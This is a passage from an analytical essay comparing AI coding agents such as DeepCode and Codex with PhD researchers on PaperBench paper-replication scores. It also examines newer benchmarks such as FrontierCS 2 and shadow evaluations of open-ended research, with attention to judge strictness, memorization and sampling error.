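With σ at 10 points, that is about 4 points, as large as DeepCode's lead. The judge is also least accurate when grading code, with an F1 of 0.72, which adds to the doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have memorized some of the papers' original code during training.

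Other features of the comparison put DeepCode at a disadvantage. Its score is an average, whereas the human score is a best@3, which is normally higher. DeepCode's best@3 is 80.4%, 8 points above the PhDs. *DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepCode took nearly two hours per paper and cost about $9 in model fees, while the PhDs had 48 hours. The evidence modestly favors DeepCode on the narrow question of who wrote more of the code in the rubric.

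### Code scores from people who had the whole task

The PhDs were not trying to maximize their code score, and they spent part of their 48 hours getting reproduce.sh to work, running experiments and waiting for results. If they had known that only code would count, they might have scored higher than 72.4% or reached that score sooner. The effect is hard to estimate because running experiments also exposes mistakes in the code. o1 scored almost the same on the code leaves of the full benchmark (43.3%) as on Code-Dev (43.4%), but it seems to have done little testing anyway.

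Nobody appears to have published a full PaperBench score for DeepCode. The project's GitHub page, HKUDS's *DeepCode*, lists only Code-Dev results. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) includes DeepCode in a test that runs the generated code and compares the code's performance with that of the official implementation, but the test uses papers other than PaperBench's.

The PhDs' scores by type of leaf show roughly what DeepCode would need to beat them on the full benchmark. Code carries an estimated 40% to 51% of the weight in the human subset, so DeepCode's code score of 75.9% would contribute 31 to 39 points to its overall score. That would beat o1's 26.6% even if none of DeepCode's code ran.

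Matching the PhDs' 41.4% would be harder. DeepCode would need to score about 18% on Execution leaves if they held all the remaining weight, or about 5% on Result Match leaves if those did. The PhDs scored 20.4% on Execution and 8.9% on Result Match. DeepCode's lead on code is so small that it would have to run experiments nearly as well as the PhDs did.

### How well a code score predicts a full score

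Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between o1's Code-Dev scores and its full scores. The line they fitted to o1's results predicts a full score of 39.2% for DeepCode and 37.6% for the PhDs, which would shrink DeepCode's 3.5-point lead on Code-Dev to 1.6 points.

The line is too imprecise to detect a difference that small. Across the 20 papers, o1's full scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the correlation also compares papers, then

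typical error for one paper ≈ 11 × √(1 − 0.48²) ≈ 10 points

For an average of three papers, the typical error is still about 6 points. The line also predicts a full score of only 50% for a perfect code score, because it reflects how often o1's code fell short when run. DeepCode's code might do much better or worse.

The link is weak partly because a crash in reproduce.sh doesn't lower a submission's Code-Dev score, and partly because the share of code leaves varies widely between papers. In the rubric for stochastic-interpolants, a paper on generative models, 58 of 69 leaves are for code, compared with 55 of 172 for bridging-data-gaps, a paper on adapting image generators to new data.

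*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, also treats code that compiles as much weaker evidence than code that reproduces a paper's numbers. Of the projects it covers, 83% disclose their code, but only 38% provide the random seeds and run records that would help others check the results.

### How the claim lost its qualifier

Li and colleagues describe their grading correctly in their methods section, but in their introduction they write that o1 achieved a "replication score" of 42.4%, far below the 72.4% of human experts. The full replication scores were 26.6% and 41.4%. Starace and colleagues also use the term for scores on a single type of leaf, but they label the type. Without that label, readers will assume that the PhDs replicated 72% of the papers.

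The two figures probably cover different sets of papers as well. Li and colleagues also say Code-Dev has 8,316 graded requirements, but that is the total for the full benchmark, and Code-Dev grades 3,674 of them.

The research group behind DeepCode had already announced the result on GitHub on October 28, 2025, as "Surpasses Human Experts". The announcement mentions Code-Dev, but the results section further down the page refers only to PaperBench and its 8,316 requirements. A reader who starts there can't tell that the scores leave out execution and results.

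The headline of a post on the programming site DEV Community calls DeepCode "The Open Source Agent That Writes Code Better Than PhDs". This is closer to the evidence than the post's text, which describes DeepCode as outperforming human experts without limiting the claim to code.

Other researchers still cite the full scores. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gives 27% for the best agent and 41% for human experts. Someone who saw 41% there and 72% in *DeepCode* could easily think the scores came from different groups of people.

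### Claude Code, Cursor and Codex on five papers

Li and colleagues also compared DeepCode with three commercial coding agents on five papers, of which only fre is in the human subset:

| Agent | Model | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5 Codex | 40.0% |

DeepCode's scores here match the first of its three runs on each paper. Li and colleagues state an average of 84.8% in their text, but the five scores average 85.4%. Over all three runs, DeepCode averaged 82.2%, and even its weakest run, at 77.0%, was 18 points ahead of Claude Code. This lead is much more convincing than the one over the PhDs, because it is several times larger and all the agents only had to write code.

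Claude Code and Cursor used the same model as DeepCode, so the difference in scores must come from how each system uses the model. DeepCode's design added about 24 points over Claude Code on these five papers. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside DeepCode added at least 15 points on every paper in the human subset, and probably more than 20 on average. These results don't clearly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that managing information well helps significantly more than scaling up the model.

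### Code-Dev results before and after DeepCode

*Paper2Code* (2025) describes an earlier system, PaperCoder, that also plans a repository before writing it. PaperCoder works in three stages: planning, analysis of each file, and code generation. Its repositories averaged 7 files and 35 functions, compared with 28 files and 122 functions in the reference repositories. PaperCoder scored 51.1% on Code-Dev with a Claude Sonnet model. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)*, also lists 64.1% for HiRAS, a system from April 2026.

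Two systems from August 2026 slightly exceeded DeepCode's average over all 20 papers. DeepRepro, by Song and colleagues, revises its plan after each round of coding to fit the files it has written and the errors it has found. ReproAgent, by Hu, Pan and colleagues, turns the paper being replicated into a list of required features and checks the finished code against it.

| System | Model | All 20 papers | Human subset |
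|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder | Claude Sonnet | 51.1% | – |
| DeepCode | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| ReproAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% | 70.7% |
| DeepRepro | GPT-5.4 | 75.1% | 77.8% |
| PhDs, best@3 | – | – | 72.4% |

DeepCode and ReproAgent have almost the same average over 20 papers, but on the three-paper human subset DeepCode scores above the PhDs and ReproAgent below them. A score of 58.5% on stay-on-topic, the paper on which DeepCode's runs also varied most, lowered ReproAgent's subset average. Hu and colleagues ran ReproAgent only once per paper, so another run might have put it above the PhDs. With so few papers and such close scores, luck and the choice of papers can easily determine whether an agent appears to beat the PhDs.

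DeepRepro's lead of 5.4 points is the largest of the three. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to grade their other runs but added o3-mini as a judge for the comparison with the PhDs. With GPT-4.1-mini, DeepRepro's average on the human subset is 76.2%, which would reduce its lead to 3.8 points. Its 75.1% on all 20 papers is also not directly comparable with DeepCode's 73.5%, because the two scores come from different judges.

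On the five papers that Li and colleagues used to test commercial agents, DeepRepro scored 84.2%, which was 1.3 points ahead of DeepCode, 17.7 ahead of Cursor and 23.2 ahead of Codex. The last margin implies a score of 61.0% for Codex, up from 40.0% in the earlier test. A newer model, a more lenient judge or both could explain the rise.

Results from the newer systems also support the finding that related code mainly helps weaker models. Related code added less than a tenth of a point to DeepRepro's score with GPT-5.4, but removing it cut ReproAgent's average with Gemini 3 Flash from 39.7% to 21.6%.

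Hu and colleagues mix code scores with full-benchmark scores in their comparisons. They list Claude 3.5 Sonnet with BasicAgent at 19.8% on Code-Dev, but the individual scores behind that average come from the full benchmark. The agent's score for code was 35.4%, so ReproAgent improves on it by about 38 points instead of the 54 they report.

The same mistake affects their comparison with AiScientist. They report that ReproAgent leads 39.7% to 30.5% when both systems use Gemini 3 Flash. But the 30.5% comes from Chen and colleagues, who graded AiScientist on execution and results as well as code. If the line fitted to o1's scores held for ReproAgent, its full score would be about 23%, below AiScientist's.

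## Full-benchmark scores of newer agents against the 2025 human baseline

Newer agents have also attempted the full benchmark, which requires code that runs and produces output matching the paper. OpenAI published its own models' scores on half of the papers in late 2025, and Chen and colleagues tested agents on all 20 in 2026. Some of these scores are close to the PhDs' 41.4%, so whether agents or PhDs appear to be ahead could depend on the choice of papers, the judge and the time limit.

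### OpenAI's scores on ten papers

OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results in system cards. PaperBench is one of several tests for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers ten papers, each needing less than 10 GB of external data. The score is for a single attempt at each paper, and the model cannot browse the internet.

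Scores on these ten papers rose quickly. The first three figures below come from the chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). The entries for the other two models are based on OpenAI's statements that GPT-5.2 scored one point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and that GPT-5.2-Codex then scored higher than both.

| Model | Released | Score on ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 24% |
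| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 34% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 39% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | above 40% |

The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little. If each score comes from one run per paper and repeated runs vary as much as o1's did, by about 6 points, the average over ten papers has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The models' settings also differed, with GPT-5.2 using high reasoning effort and the two Codex models using a setting called Extra High.

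OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to compress its record of a task whenever its context fills up, so that it can keep working over millions of tokens. Lost records may have held o1 back, so this training could explain some of the rise. But GPT-5.2, which lacks this ability, scored only one point lower on PaperBench. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 scored 11 points lower on CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and cites the older model's ability to work across several context windows. Either that ability matters less on PaperBench, or GPT-5.2's other improvements made up for the lack of it.

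A score of 40% is not directly comparable with the PhDs' 41.4% because the two cover different sets of papers. OpenAI does not name the ten papers in its descriptions of the test, so some or all of the papers the PhDs attempted may be missing. Papers that need little data probably take fewer resources to replicate, which would favor the models. The ban on browsing puts the models at a disadvantage, since the PhDs could look up documentation and ask ChatGPT for help. OpenAI also does not specify the time limit, hardware or judge.

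OpenAI did not conclude that its models had caught up with researchers. None of them reached its High threshold for self-improvement, which it defines as equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer and at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the tests ruled out this level for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) also puts that model below High.

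Other tests probably mattered more in these decisions. In one of them, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, models must diagnose 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 scored 2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 8%, which was still the highest score when OpenAI released GPT-5.2.

OpenAI does not mention the PhDs' score when it describes PaperBench in the system cards. It makes much more use of human baselines for biology in the same documents. In one test, 19 scientists with PhDs answered questions about laboratory protocols, and OpenAI reports their median score. In another, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for models. PaperBench has only three final human submissions, which are too few for a meaningful percentile.

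METR's results for the same models show how a model can score near 40% with limited ability to work independently. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could complete half of the software tasks that take people 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range for that task length of 75 minutes to almost six hours. Replicating a paper takes far longer, but PaperBench gives partial credit, so a model can earn 40% by completing many short pieces of the work without ever replicating a whole paper.

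### The 2026 scores on the human subset

Chen and colleagues gave every agent one Nvidia H20 graphics processor and 24 hours per paper, and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. Their AiScientist system ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the open-weight GLM-5. For comparison, they tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model, and neither Gemini 3 Flash nor GLM-5 was the strongest model available at the time.

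They published a score for every paper, which makes it possible to calculate averages for the human subset:

| Paper | Codex, GPT-5.5 | AiScientist, Gemini 3 Flash | AiScientist, GLM-5 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-in-one | 52.9% | 46.3% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| fre | 14.1% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| stay-on-topic | 32.3% | 20.1% | 14.8% | 32.3% |
| Human subset | 33.1% | 33.9% | 31.1% | 40.2% |
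| All 20 papers | 29.5% | 30.5% | 33.7% | 37.5% |

On the three-paper human subset, all three systems beat o1's 26.6% but scored 7 to 11 points below the PhDs. The GLM-5 version of AiScientist had the lowest score of the three systems on this subset, although it had the highest over all 20 papers.

The last column is the closest match to the human score, which uses the leading attempt out of three on each paper. Taking the best of the three agents on each paper gives 40.2%, 1.2 points below the PhDs. However, the three agent attempts come from different systems rather than repeated runs of one system. The agents also have a slight advantage because their best attempts are chosen by final score, whereas OpenAI had to choose the leading human attempts after a week.

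Codex's average was pulled down mainly by its score of 14.1% on fre. o1 averaged 31.3% on that paper in the 12-hour runs. Codex beat both versions of AiScientist on the other two papers, and if it had matched AiScientist's 35.2% on fre, its average would have been 40.2%. Because Codex uses a much stronger model than o1, its low score on fre suggests a bad run, perhaps one that crashed.

Each score probably does come from a single run. Chen and colleagues give error bars over three runs for MLE-Bench Lite but none for PaperBench, and they note that grading all 20 papers once costs about $832, which limits how often they can repeat the test. With run-to-run variation like o1's, an average over three papers has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The human score varies too, by about 4.3 points if the PhDs' attempts at one paper have a standard deviation of 10. Together,

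typical error in the gap ≈ √(3.5² + 4.3²) ≈ 5.5 points

Codex trails the PhDs by 8.3 points, about one and a half times this error. If the same systems were compared with new PhDs, the PhDs would more likely than not score higher again, but Codex could plausibly come out ahead. This estimate doesn't account for the differences in time, hardware and judge.

Chen and colleagues also compared the papers on which AiScientist did well with those on which it did badly. On the high-scoring papers, it spent more of its steps checking its work and fewer running experiments. This fits evidence from other benchmarks that agents lose points by not validating their results. But the comparison doesn't show that checking raised the scores, because the two groups contain different papers, and an agent that gets an easy paper working early has more time left to check its work.

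### Time, hardware and the judge

The agents had 24 hours, half as much time as the PhDs. After 24 hours, the PhDs had only just matched o1's score of roughly 25%. If they then improved steadily to 41.4%, they passed the three newer systems' final scores between about hour 33 and hour 37. At 24 hours, these systems would have been ahead by 6 to 9 points, provided that the two judges' scores are comparable. The agents might also have improved with another 24 hours.

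The H20 gives the agents an advantage because it has far more memory than the A10 that most of the PhDs used, so agents could train larger models and run more examples at once. How much this matters depends on the paper and on whether agents run long experiments at all.

The change of judge could matter more than either. There are no published human scores from GPT-5.4, but Chen and colleagues also ran the two original scaffolds, which gives an indirect comparison. These are averages over all 20 papers:

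| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Time limit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | 12 hours | o3-mini |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | 12 hours | o3-mini |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.3% | 20.6% | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 |
| GLM-5 | 22.6% | 22.4% | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-5 are about a year newer than o1, and they had twice the time and better hardware. But neither matched o1 with IterativeAgent, and with BasicAgent they did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They are probably better at replicating papers than the older models, so the most plausible explanation for their low scores is that GPT-5.4 grades more strictly than o3-mini. IterativeAgent's prompts may suit o1 unusually well, but that wouldn't explain the BasicAgent scores.

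OpenAI's scores support this. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 40% on ten papers, while in Chen and colleagues' test, Codex with the newer GPT-5.5 averaged 29.5% on all 20. OpenAI's ten papers may be easier, but Codex averaged only 43.2% on its ten highest-scoring papers, so the choice of papers could explain the whole difference only if OpenAI had picked almost exactly those ten. A more lenient judge, a longer time limit or a better scaffold probably accounts for part of it. If GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge than o3-mini, GPT-5.5 was less than 8 points behind the PhDs and could even have been ahead.

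### Memorized code

Newer models' training data may also include the papers' original code, since the papers date from 2024 and their repositories are online. OpenAI released the grading rubrics with the benchmark in April 2025, so the training data of models trained since then may include those too.

Memorization could easily raise scores enough to matter. Code makes up 40% to 51% of the weight in the human subset, so remembered code that raised an agent's code score by 20 points would add 8 to 10 points to its replication score, as much as the gap between Codex and the PhDs. The benefit could be larger still, because remembered code is already debugged and therefore more likely to run and produce the right results.

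The scores for individual papers make wholesale copying from memory unlikely. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored below 15% on five of the 20 papers, including 1.5% on one called ftrl. An agent that reproduced those papers' repositories from memory would have earned much more from the code leaves alone. Partial recall is harder to rule out. A model might remember an unusual setting that a paper leaves out, or how an experiment was organized. The spread in Codex's scores, from 1.5% to 57.1%, could reflect the papers' difficulty as easily as what GPT-5.5 remembers.

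Comparing submissions with the authors' repositories would detect close copying. Using papers that appeared after a model's training data ends would be more reliable, but it would require writing new rubrics and recruiting new PhDs. Two studies from 2026 compare agents with researchers in ways that reduce the problem without needing a rubric of many small requirements.

### Beating the authors' code in FrontierCS 2

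*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses code that researchers released with their papers as the human baseline. For 47 of the 48 tasks, Mang, Zheng and colleagues delete the part of a paper's repository that implements its main contribution and ask an agent to write a replacement that performs better than the original. The other task is a code-breaking challenge. The tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, from databases and cryptography to robotics and machine learning.

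One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method that speeds up AI video generation by computing some parts of the model's attention exactly and estimating the rest. Mang and colleagues removed the central class and three of its routines but left the code that calls them. To pass, the agent's version must take at most 96% of the original's time on every test video, while three measures of image quality stay within narrow limits.

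The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit versions as often as it likes and sees how each one scores on development tests. At the end it chooses one version, which a program grades on tests the agent has never seen. A run passes only if that version meets the target on every measure and every test.

Mang and colleagues ran 12 agents once on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 28 of the 48 tasks (58%), and all the others passed fewer than half. There were 16 tasks that no agent passed. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that the public leaderboard has since grown to 20 models, with Claude Opus 5.5 still first and two Gemini 4 models on 26 passes each.

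This design handles memorization better than PaperBench does. An agent that remembers the deleted code perfectly can only match it, and in a task like SVG-EAR a tie counts as a failure. Recall could still give an agent a strong starting point, and Mang and colleagues are holding back more than 100 further tasks.

The agents' successes include design ideas. In a task about looking up a database entry without revealing which one, the paper's server sends the user a check value for every group of entries. The user needs only one of these values, but asking for it alone would reveal the previous lookup. Muse Wonder 1.0, a model from Meta, replaced all the values with two checksums, from which the user can recover the right one. Some disk arrays use the same idea to rebuild two failed disks. Muse Wonder's lookups were much smaller than the paper's or those of any other agent that passed.

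However, an agent can pass without producing better research, or fail despite very good work. In a task on scheduling network packets, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the fastest circuit, but it was among the largest and could not handle queues as big as the paper intended. Neither drawback affected the grade. No agent passed the SVG-EAR task, but GPT-6 Astra generated every video faster than the paper's method did, and its videos were better on average. It failed because the image quality of two videos fell outside the limits.

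The human standard here is much higher than PaperBench's in one respect, because the authors' code is the finished product of a research project rather than 48 hours of work on somebody else's paper. It is lower in another, because the agent starts with a working repository, a clear target and regular feedback, and the authors have already shown that the approach works. The authors also were not trying to beat a threshold on these particular tests. Mang and colleagues did not ask other researchers to attempt the tasks in five hours, so the 58% pass rate measures how often Opus 5.5 improved on published code, not whether it works better than a person with the same time.

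### Shadow evaluations of open-ended research

Improving a known method leaves out much of what researchers do, such as choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this broader work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The answer was not yet public, so the agent could not have memorized it.

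The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 of model credit, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access.

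Both reviewers rejected the agent's paper. The first paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the second scored 1. The reviewers objected to poorly justified experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow. They found a few minor results interesting and thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistics and a bug in the scaffold. This surprised the study's collaborators. Before seeing any results, 9 of the 11 who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments. The agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against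 them.

The two agents had six days and a much stronger model, but they still planned poorly, as Starace and colleagues had seen agents do in 2025. One set aside about 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often after small tests on weak data, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. Each finished with more than half of its model credit unspent.

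The agents also had useful criticism from a copy of the model acting as a referee. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues caution that the referee may reject everything, since it never had a good paper to judge.

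The comparison with researchers is looser than in PaperBench. The human authors had spent months on their questions, while the agents had six days, and nobody asked the reviewers to score a human paper produced in six days. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in their summary of the work, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could influence how they do such research. Their team released the reviews so that others can check them. It also released the logs and the agent's paper for the study that has since become public.

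Two papers are also a very small sample. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, also attempted one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways, so the failures are less likely to be specific to one model or scaffold. Both models originally tested are older than the best agents in FrontierCS 2. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.
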